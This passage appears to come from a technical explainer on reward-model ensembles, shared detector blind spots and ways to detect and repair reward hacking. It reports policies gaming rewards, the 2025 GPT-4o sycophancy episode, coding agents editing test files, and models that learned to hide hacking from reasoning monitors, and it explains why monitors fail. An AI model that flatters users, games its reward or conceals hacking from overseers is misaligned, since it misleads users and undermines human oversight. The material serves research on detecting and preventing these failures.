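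They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-K, for K up to 12,500, all three rules led to better final quality than a typical single model. The improvement was about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when some were flipped. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean showed some once a quarter of the labels were wrong.

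Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The researchers used PPO, a standard training algorithm that predates GRPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score and penalising variance each reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy and greatly reduced quality.

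When the policy trained on the mean of the five models' scores, it could gain from outputs that only one or two models overrated. The variance penalty made those outputs less rewarding, and the disagreement among the models suggests that this is why it worked. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the penalty.

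However, the design makes a shared blind spot unlikely. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so if it favors long answers, long answers count as better. The flipped labels are wrong at random, and random errors are unlikely to give five models the same bias. These benefits therefore apply best to panels whose errors come from noise and limited training. Ready-made classifiers can also share errors that came from their labels.

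### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a more cautious conclusion in the same year. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their seeds, which set the starting parameters and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

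They formed two kinds of ensemble from these. A finetune ensemble has five members from one pretraining run, while a pretrain ensemble has one member from each of the five runs. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. The third used entailment detectors to train a news summariser.

The table gives the share of prompts on which the selected output beat the starting model's output. It covers the 3-billion-parameter reward models, combined by their mean. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same labels judged the outputs.

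| Reward | Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | Assistant replies, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Using five pretraining runs instead of one added 2.7 percentage points on the summaries and 1.1 on the replies. The combination rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiment. For the pretrain ensembles in the table, the mean did best and the minimum worst on both tasks.

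Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how much related models agree on the best output. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above an average output. Other models from the same pretraining run scored the same pick 1.96 points above average, and models from different runs scored it 1.68 points above. Checking the pick with a closely related model would therefore confirm 89% of the apparent gain, compared with 76% for a more distant one. Even the 1.68 points could include error, because all the models were trained on the same labels.

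The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy moved further from its starting point. The next table shows the judge's average score for Reddit summaries when the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01:

| Reward | 220-million-parameter reward models | 770-million-parameter reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | −0.46 to −1.78 | 1.51 to 1.43 |
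| Finetune ensemble | −0.46 to −1.31 | 1.66 to 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble | −0.34 to −0.82 | 1.85 to 2.04 |

Only the larger pretrain ensemble benefited from the extra freedom. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the judge's score rose in all three cases, but those scores may have been too high. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared outputs using a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on these labels, and this comparison revealed more reward hacking. They concluded that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model can overestimate the policy's quality. The two judges also differ in base model and size, so shared data may explain only part of the gap between their results.

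### Habits that every member rewarded

The researchers then looked for ways the trained policies had drifted far from the human-labelled examples. They examined the 770-million-parameter pretrain ensemble and its five members, and found several habits that the whole ensemble encouraged.

On the assistant task, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists. After training, roughly 50% were lists for the ensemble and for three of its members. On the Reddit task, training with the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest passage copied from the post.

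These habits may have different origins. The people who labelled the Reddit summaries slightly preferred longer ones and ones that copied more, so training probably amplified a tendency already in the labels. In the assistant task, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the shared bias toward lists could come from a subtler pattern in the labels or from the web text that all five pretraining runs sampled. The experiment can't separate these explanations because, within each panel, every member had the same preference data and pretraining corpus.

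### The entailment detectors

The news task comes closest to a reward built from ready-made classifiers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained its detectors on ANLI, a public entailment dataset, and used them to reward a summariser. On ordinary test data, these detectors were the most accurate reward models. The 3-billion-parameter versions averaged 91.3%, compared with 71.4% for the Reddit models and 69.2% for the assistant models.

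Yet ensembles helped least on this task, improving only slightly on single detectors. It made little difference whether their members came from one pretraining run or five. With any single detector or the ensemble as the reward, the summaries quickly became shorter and lost most of their specific figures. The researchers suspect that when factual consistency is the only objective, all the detectors reward the same simple strategy of writing less.

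One article in the dataset reports that four brothers, aged 37 to 50, denied fraudulent trading at a charity between 2008 and 2014. A summary that gives the ages and dates can get any of them wrong. "Four brothers appeared in court" is much safer, and even a perfect entailment detector would give it the highest score because the article fully supports it.

At least part of the problem is therefore that the combined reward leaves out a property, which shared training data can't explain. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) includes such cases in its definition of hacking. A combined reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse, by the true reward, than some policy with a lower combined reward, even if no individual detector is wrong.

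Adding a second entailment detector would not bring back the missing details, even if the two detectors shared no training data. If a developer gave the second detector weight without reducing the first one's, the incentive to leave details out would grow stronger.

### Why different seeds fail far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the persistent habits to how ensembles behave on unfamiliar inputs. Models with different seeds tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad training examples, so disagreement there is a useful warning. Far from the training data, they can all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. A policy's outputs can move into these unfamiliar regions during training.

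Suppose five reward models learn from summaries of 20 to 40 words, a range in which longer summaries are better. Each model fits a straight line, with slopes of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per word. True quality falls beyond 40 words, but the training data contains no summaries that long.

| Length of summary | Lowest score | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance |
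|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| 100 words | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.41 | 9.0 |
| 200 words | 16.0 | 20.0 | 2.83 | 16.0 |

The models' scores differ five times as much for the 200-word summary as for the 40-word one, but every model scores the longer summary higher, and every rule in the table ranks it higher. The variance penalty would start to discourage longer summaries only after 500 words.

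Eisenstein and colleagues found that the real reward models also disagreed more during reinforcement learning, as the rank correlation between their scores fell, especially with a weak KL penalty. A developer who watched only the disagreement might conclude that the panel was becoming more diverse, while the policy was exploiting something the models still agreed on.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

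Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids the extra computation by averaging the models' weights, or internal parameters, so that training needs only one network. The reward models start from the same pretrained model and differ in settings such as the learning rate and the order of the training data.

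Policies trained with the averaged model did better on the Reddit summaries. The best one, which used an average of six reward models, beat a policy trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The large PaLM model that had labelled the training data also judged the comparisons, so they could not reveal its blind spots. Averaging ten models delayed the eventual decline in quality but didn't raise the peak.

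A theoretical analysis by Ramé and colleagues suggests which errors the method removes. In a simplified model with many training runs, if a fraction $p$ of the runs learns to use some feature of the text, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging the parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. A quirk that 20% of the runs learn therefore keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged and 4% when parameters are averaged, but a bias that every run learns keeps all of its influence either way. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and expect the averaged model to favour long summaries if all its members do.

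The method is also of little use for combining downloaded detectors. Averaging parameters works only when the models share an architecture and a pretrained starting point, so a developer can't use it to merge a toxicity classifier based on one model with an entailment detector based on another. A lineage audit would flag any panel that meets this requirement, because its detectors share a pretrained starting point.

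*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared these approaches on a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters. It tested ensembles of four seeds, a weight-averaged group of three, and its own method, which trains several copies of a model's internal layers together and then merges them. This method generally scored highest, but its score still declined after peaking. The scores came from a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data, which could easily miss a flaw that came from the labels.

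### Image scorers that overlook distortions

The experiments from 2023 and 2024 mostly varied seeds and training settings. Hong and colleagues used detectors that differ much more. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, with each of these rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preferences
- GDino, an object detector
- ORM, a language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and GDino combined

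Each reward, used alone, mainly improved scores similar to it. GDino and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours and made the images match their prompts less well. Most scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains, though the images still looked oversaturated.

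To find out whether existing scorers could recognise artifacts, such as the distorted objects and duplicated limbs that appeared under all four rewards, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one contained an artifact. The accuracy below counts a tie as half a correct answer:

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the image with an artifact | Accuracy |
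|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

Models with similar accuracies had different weaknesses. GDino usually doesn't penalize an artifact. It gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, though it was right 78% of the time when the scores differed. HPS always gave the two images different scores, but its accuracy was hardly better than chance. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score scored the distorted image higher more often than chance would explain, so a policy could increase its reward by producing some kinds of artifact.

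The table doesn't show how often the scorers were wrong about the same pairs, so it can't be used to calculate an error correlation. It also covers only one flaw in images that the researchers chose for the purpose. Scorers that aren't based on CLIP share the blind spot too, so the most likely common cause is that nobody built these scorers to check for impossible anatomy or broken objects.

Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by building a detector for the missing property. The detector, ArtifactReward, uses Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, with its parameters unchanged. They started with a simple question about whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts, then used about 200 labelled images to improve the question's wording. In each round, an automatic procedure collected images the model had misjudged, proposed new prompts to address the mistakes,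 and kept the best ones. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

ArtifactReward preferred the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 80%. That figure is a fair estimate only if the test pairs were separate from the images used to improve the prompt. Its effect in training is stronger evidence. GPT-4o, which was not part of the reward, rated the realism of images from two sizes of Janus-Pro:

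| Training reward | 1 billion parameters: without, then with ArtifactReward | 7 billion parameters: without, then with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45, 0.58 | 0.47, 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48, 0.56 | 0.58, 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.57, 0.65 |
| T2I-R1's combination | 0.49, 0.56 | 0.59, 0.65 |

Before this training, the smaller generator scored 0.36 for realism and the larger one 0.55. Training the larger generator with HPS or GDino alone therefore lowered its realism, while training it with both raised it slightly. T2I-R1's panel, which contains more detectors of the usual kinds, produced realism scores only about 0.01 to 0.02 higher than HPS and GDino together. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and GDino raised realism by 0.10 in the smaller generator and 0.08 in the larger one. This usually lowered the aesthetic score, because the colours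 became less vivid.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also found that using multiple rewards delayed hacking and made it less severe. The policy could still settle on shortcuts, such as plain or missing backgrounds, if trained long enough, so the paper recommends stopping early.

### Evaluators from four developers

A panel may do better when its members come from different developers and all judge the same property. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. An evaluator model read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability the evaluator assigned to "yes".

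A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as both policy and evaluator, and at first its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, even though the reward didn't use the correct answers. It improved almost as fast as a model rewarded for matching the known answers. When the researchers kept training it, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question suggests.

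They then replaced the single evaluator with four: the Qwen policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became the average of their log-probabilities. Like the sum of logarithms in the last section, this average drops sharply when one evaluator gives a low probability. If three evaluators put the chance of a correct answer at 99% and the fourth at 1%, the average is −1.16, compared with −0.22 if all four put it at 80%.

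The reward rose more smoothly with four evaluators, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The policy again found formulaic solutions. Rentschler and Roberts say most of the evaluators endorsed them even though the answers were wrong. A common base model can't explain this, because three of the evaluators came from other model families. The evaluators may have learned from overlapping web text, and all four answered the same leading question. The experiment didn't vary either, so the source of the shared weakness remains unknown.

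A few known answers helped much more than three extra evaluators. The researchers returned to the single evaluator and put the correct answer in its prompt for 10% of the training problems. Accuracy then stayed stable, and it declined only slightly when they did this for 1% of the problems. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an evaluator given the correct answer may impose a very large penalty on a wrong one. This could explain why so few known answers were enough.

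### Three reward models and one missing marker

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a shared failure with a much simpler cause in *RLAR*. They trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of maths, programming, translation and conversation, using a different reward in each run. Three of the rewards were classifier-type reward models. Two were Skywork models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, and the third was Seed-X, which was designed for translation.

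The training data included two sets of maths problems with different instructions. GSM8K required a marker of four hash signs before the final answer, while the MATH dataset required the answer in a box. Accuracy on the two test sets was as follows:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% | 19.8% |
| Skywork, Llama-based | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen-based | 0.0% | 67.0% |
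| Seed-X | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| Skywork Critic, which explains its verdicts | 51.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Exact rules for maths and code | 95.3% | 53.8% |

The three policies scored zero because they had learned to put every answer in a box, which the GSM8K test marked wrong, not because they had forgotten how to do arithmetic. The reward models evidently penalised the missing hash signs too little. An exact check for the hash signs would have caught the error every time.

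Feng and colleagues used each reward model separately, not as an ensemble, but if all three are insensitive to the marker, their average is too. Their shared failure can't come from a single base model, because the two Skywork models have different ones. It isn't clear evidence of shared preference data either, because a reward model that gives general grades for helpfulness or translation may give little weight to a small formatting instruction.

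The results also depended on the policy. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the same three rewards reduced its GSM8K score from 60.5% to between 1.2% and 16.2%. The exact rules also reduced it, to 42.4%, so a blind spot in the reward can't fully explain the decline.

A separate test, which involved no training, shows that adding reward models indiscriminately can lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues took the top 50 classification models from a public leaderboard and averaged their scores on about 400 items, each with one good response and three worse ones. A model or average passed an item if it gave the good response more than half of the total probability. The best single model passed 87.2% of the items, an average of two passed 87.4%, an average of ten passed 77.9%, and an average of all fifty passed 51.5%.

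Shared errors may not be the cause of this decline, because the larger panels include weaker models and averaging raw scores gives more influence to models that score on larger scales. The items that all fifty models failed are more informative about shared errors. They make up about 6.5% of the total, so even a selector that always chose the right model for each item could have passed only 93.5%.

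### Separating shared data from other causes

None of these experiments varied the training data while keeping the base model and the labellers' instructions the same. An earlier experiment that Eisenstein and colleagues describe comes closer. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gap exposes errors specific to the first model, but not biases that run through the whole dataset or that both reward models inherited from their pretraining data.

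The effects of training data and base models are also hard to separate in public reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlated with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the responses in popular preference datasets, so a reward model could learn to favour their style from its training data. Many reward models are also built on Llama, Qwen or Gemma, and could inherit the preference from the base model.

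A developer with the resources to train detectors could separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared base model by training a detector on each combination of two datasets and two base models. Suppose that, on outputs from a trained policy, the error correlation is 0.5 for detectors that share only data, 0.3 for those that share only a base model, and 0.2 for those that share neither. Shared data would then account for more of the correlation than a shared base model. The 0.2 correlation between detectors that share neither could come from labelling instructions that both datasets followed, overlapping pretraining text, or outputs that are hard for any detector to judge. Work on molecule design has compared scorers trained on the same data with those trained on different data, but the language and image experiments above did not include this comparison.

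Developers who only download detectors can't run the crossed experiment, but they can still use the overall human verdicts they collected for the error matrix to find a property that no detector measures.

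## Checking for exploitation during training and repairing the reward

Developers who download their detectors usually can't remove the shared errors before training, so they need to notice when the policy starts to exploit those errors. They can't tell from the reward, because it rises whether or not the outputs improve.

The main check is a held-out scorer, a detector that the developer keeps out of the reward and uses only to score the policy's outputs. It should share as little lineage as possible with the detectors in the reward. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and so does each detector's error, as in the normal model of best-of-K. Outputs that score 3 points above the mean on the reward's detector are then, on average, only 1.5 points above the mean in true quality. A held-out scorer with independent errors would also score them 1.5 points above the mean on average. If its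 errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the detector's, it would score them 2.4 points above the mean on average and hide 60% of the 1.5-point overstatement.

Simple statistics of the outputs can reveal habits that every scorer rewards, such as the list format that became common in the replies of Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant. For a summariser, useful statistics include the length, the share of summaries written as lists, the longest passage copied from the document, and the number of the document's figures that the summary keeps. The developer should compute them on the same prompts each time and compare them with the starting model's. If 8% of the starting model's outputs are lists, a sample of 200 has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so a later share of 14% is unlikely to be chance. Such a change may still be harmless. For example, Roit and colleagues' raters preferred the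 shorter summaries that training produced.

Someone therefore has to read the outputs. A random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a flaw that affects 5% of outputs. The developer can add the outputs on which the reward and the held-out scorer disagree most. These are more likely to be bad, but they don't show how common a flaw is. Readers should see the source document, but not the scores or which model wrote each output. Without the source, they wouldn't know that the bridge must close, and the copied sentence about the bridge inspectors would look fine.

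The developer should also decide before training which results will end the run, because it is tempting to explain away a bad check while the reward is rising. One possible rule is to test the policy every 100 steps and stop if the held-out score falls clearly below its previous best on two checks in a row. Suppose each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 checks, stopping at the first alarm would end 64% of sound runs, while requiring two in a row would end about 4.4%.

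After stopping training, the developer goes back to the best checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the policy. Choosing it by held-out score is a mild form of optimisation. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the standard error of each average score is 0.01, the chosen checkpoint's score will be about 0.019 too high. Scoring it again on fresh prompts removes that bias, but not the scorer's own errors.

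### A dispute over control scores in molecule design

Drug designers ran into these problems with small classifiers and few labels. They use generative models to propose molecules, and a common reward is a classifier's estimate of how likely a molecule is to be active against a chosen protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested whether searching for molecules with high rewards exploits the classifier in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). They split each dataset in half and trained three random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. Each forest scores a molecule by the share of its trees that predict activity.

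| Classifier | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | First half | The reward |
| Model control | First half, with another random seed | Tracked only |
| Data control | Second half | Tracked only |

Three search algorithms all raised the optimisation score, but both control scores lagged behind it and in some runs declined. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one model and one sample of data. They advised stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

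That conclusion assumes that the three classifiers agreed about high-scoring molecules before the search began. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) tested this assumption on a tenth of each dataset, which they set aside before training the classifiers, and found that the classifiers did not agree. Among the held-out molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the data control's scores differed from the optimisation scores by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the EGFR dataset, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimisation classifier and below 0.2 on the data control. A search that found more molecules like these would have produced a gap without exploiting anything new.

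The datasets were small enough to make such disagreement likely:

| Dataset | Molecules | Active molecules | Actives per classifier, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 | 18 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 | 63 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 | 27 |

The last column is calculated by removing a tenth of the data and halving the rest. The held-out tenth of the EGFR data would contain only about four actives. Langevin and colleagues enlarged the held-out sets tenfold with close chemical variants, which needed no labels because the comparison uses only the classifiers' scores. This makes the estimates smoother, but variants of the same molecule are not independent evidence.

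They then calculated how large a gap to expect at each stage of the search:

1. Divide the range of optimisation scores into 25 bands, and record the control scores of the held-out molecules in each band.
2. For every molecule that the search produces at a given step, draw ten control scores at random from its band.
3. Find the range that contains 95% of the draws, called a tolerance interval.
4. Check whether the actual control scores fall below it.

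They never did. The disagreement that existed before the search could therefore account for the whole gap.

This test is lenient, however, because the intervals describe individual molecules, while the plotted control scores are averages over many. Suppose the expected control scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so that the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. An average of 0.25 over 100 molecules would lie well inside the interval, even though it is ten standard errors below the expected average. The method also has no held-out molecules to sample when the search reaches scores that none of them had. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the search may still have exploited the classifiers.

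### Redesigned tasks, and molecules that still looked wrong

Langevin and colleagues next built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they formed 18 pairs of similar active molecules and 46 pairs of similar inactive ones, then split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they kept the data but changed the forests, using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three training molecules at the end of every branch instead of one. Both changes make a forest less dependent on single examples. They also started the search from the held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large public database.

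On both tasks the control scores kept up with the optimisation score. Langevin and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' initial agreement and the suitable starting molecules. The result is good news for developers who have the resources to improve their detectors before training.

The pairing also made the control less independent, because two classifiers trained on near-copies of the same molecules will tend to agree even where both are wrong. All the classifiers also take the same input, a 1,024-bit fingerprint that records which chemical fragments a molecule contains, so no control could detect a problem that the fingerprint leaves out. On ALDH1, one algorithm still produced molecules that no chemist would consider drug-like, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The control scores did not fall behind on this task, so a developer who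 followed only them would have had no reason to stop.

Renz and colleagues' stopping advice still holds despite the reply, because a flat control score means further search is gaining nothing the control can measure, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the detectors disagreed from the start, the developer needs better detectors. If the disagreement grew beyond what the starting outputs predict, the policy has probably found something new to exploit.

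### Measuring the expected score first

A developer can tell the two apart by measuring how the held-out score depends on the reward before training. Let $m(r)$ be the average held-out score of the starting model's outputs that earn reward $r$. At training step $t$, the shortfall is

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\,m(R)\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\,h\,]$$

where $h$ is the actual held-out score and both averages cover the current policy's outputs. The reward and the held-out scorer don't need a common scale. Suppose the summariser's developers group the rewards into three bands:

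| Reward | Average held-out score, starting model | Starting model's outputs | Trained policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 30% | 5% |
| Middle | 0.55 | 40% | 15% |
| High | 0.70 | 30% | 80% |

The starting model's held-out average is 0.52. If high-reward outputs are still as good as they were, the trained policy should average 0.66. An average of 0.65 would not be a concern. An average of 0.55 would be a shortfall of 0.11, but a rule that only checks for a decline would miss it because the score has risen since training began.

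A random sample from the starting model may contain too few examples in the high band, but the developers can add the best-of-64 winners they collected for the error matrix. They should compare averages with averages and compute a confidence interval for the difference, which avoids the leniency of Langevin and colleagues' test.

The shortfall measures only what has become worse since training began, and only as far as the held-out scorer can detect it. The reward already overrated high-scoring outputs before training, so outputs can still be overrated when the shortfall is zero.

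### When the launch test resembles the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One of the update's several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

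OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which involved user ratings, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward could do damage even if it was usually right. OpenAI still calls it useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The account doesn't report how the reward signals were weighted or separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

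Before release, offline tests of behaviour and a trial with a small share of users gave generally positive results. But such trials measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that the update had added to the reward. A lineage audit would have shown that the reward and the trial relied on the same kind of label. If people tend to like being flattered, flattery would raise scores on both.

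Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impression, and it released the model because the trial users had liked it. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

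OpenAI has since said that it will let problems of this kind block a launch even when the metrics look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. The first change resembles a stopping rule fixed in advance. For example, a developer could decide that if two of five readers independently report the same problem, the run pauses until someone has measured how common it is. Readers will raise some false alarms, but pausing a run is much less disruptive than recalling a released model.

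### Why a detector in the reward makes a poor monitor

Keeping a good detector out of the reward can be worthwhile, because training on a detector removes the flaws it detects and leaves the ones it misses. It then catches a smaller share of flaws, even if the detector never changes.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are bad and a detector catches 180 of them. Training then removes 90% of the flagged outputs, which leaves 18 flagged and 20 missed. The detector now catches 47% of bad outputs, down from 90%, even though the policy has not learned to evade it. Now suppose instead that a third of the 162 outputs removed from the flagged group were replaced by bad outputs that the detector misses. That leaves 18 flagged and 74 missed. The number of flagged outputs has still fallen by 90%, but the number of bad outputs has fallen by only 54%, from 200 to 92, and the detector catches about a fifth of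 them.

Google found a similar pattern in a small training run that it analysed to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

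If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and hacks it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while hacking increased. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

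OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when optimisation was weak. A developer with several suitable detectors can use some in the reward and keep the rest for checking, as long as the two groups have different lineages.

Some checks don't use the outputs' scores. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Such a probe is better suited to catching an agent that cheats on a test than a summariser that has drifted into copying, because that drift may produce no comparable signal. Training against the probe would probably also make it less reliable.

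A held-out check can also add very little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave programming agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. A judge can see an edited file, but an omission from a summary leaves no such trace, so the judge would have to compare the summary with the document to find what is missing.

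### Stress-testing the detectors

The checks so far detect a flaw only after the policy has found it. In an evaluator stress test, which Akter and colleagues proposed in 2026, the developer looks for flaws directly by editing outputs and seeing how the scores change. For example, turning a paragraph into a list or adding a confident closing sentence should not change the score, while changing a date or deleting the main conclusion should lower it.

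For the summariser, the developers could take a good summary of the bridge report and delete the clause about the closure. If the composite reward doesn't fall, they have found the blind spot before the summariser learns to exploit it. An hour of such edits covers only the flaws that someone thinks of, but it needs no labels, because the developers know how each edit changed the quality.

Developers can test during training how much of a rise in reward comes from presentation. Suppose the reward has risen by 0.20 since training began. The developers rewrite samples from the starting model and the current policy in the same plain style and at the same length, then score both sets again. If the difference shrinks to 0.05, presentation accounts for three quarters of the improvement. People should check some of the rewrites, since a rewrite that drops a fact would also lower the score.

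*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is in effect a large stress test for reward models. It contains 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one, and covers 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each sound answer while keeping its length and structure. Law students supervised by attorneys reviewed the results. The flawed answers were only 1% longer on average, so a preference for longer answers could hardly explain the scores.

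All eight reward models had at least one weak spot, with a pass rate below 70%, but the weak spots differed. Two 3-billion-parameter models, both based on Llama 3.2, diverged when the flawed answer had lost its necessary caveats: one preferred the sound answer in only 21% of pairs, the other in 76%. A developer could use such differences, which a lineage audit can't reveal, to choose a held-out scorer that is strong where the reward is weak.

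### Adding the missing detector

Once the developer knows which flaw the policy is exploiting, the most direct repair is to add a detector for it. ArtifactReward did this for distorted images. The new detector can change which outputs earn a high reward, and the tradeoff may look alarming.

Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, give an example from drug design. They started with a docking program, which estimates how tightly a molecule would bind to a protein. Used alone as the reward, it led to heavy, greasy molecules with excellent docking scores and little resemblance to drugs. They then compared two broader rewards, each the geometric mean of its scores. One combined docking with a planner that checks whether it can find a way to synthesise the molecule. The other added scorers for drug-likeness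 and for ease of synthesis. The results are averages over ten runs of one version of their model, each with 1,000 molecules scored:

| | Docking and planner | All four scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules above the docking threshold | 175 | 5 |
| Molecular weight | 442 | 368 |
| Drug-likeness (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Share for which the planner found a route | 84% | 91% |

The extra scorers nearly doubled drug-likeness but cut the number of hits by 97%. That figure overstates the loss, because the docking program determines what counts as a hit, and Guo and Schwaller had already shown that it scores greasy molecules too highly. Some of the 170 missing hits were probably never worth having, so the old reward is a poor measure of what is lost in a repair.

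The last row has the opposite problem. The planner was part of both rewards, so a high share of solved routes shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence that a chemist could make the molecules. Guo and Schwaller say they don't claim to guarantee that. Any detector added to the reward as a repair also stops being an independent check.

### Retraining or editing a detector

The developer can also train on the outputs that exploited the detector, by pairing each with a better output to the same prompt and fine-tuning the detector to prefer the better one. Liu, Bo and colleagues tried this on their eight reward models, mixing the pairs with ordinary preference data. For the kinds of flaw they targeted, the better of their two mixtures raised each model's accuracy at picking the sound answer from a pair by 2 to 17 percentage points.

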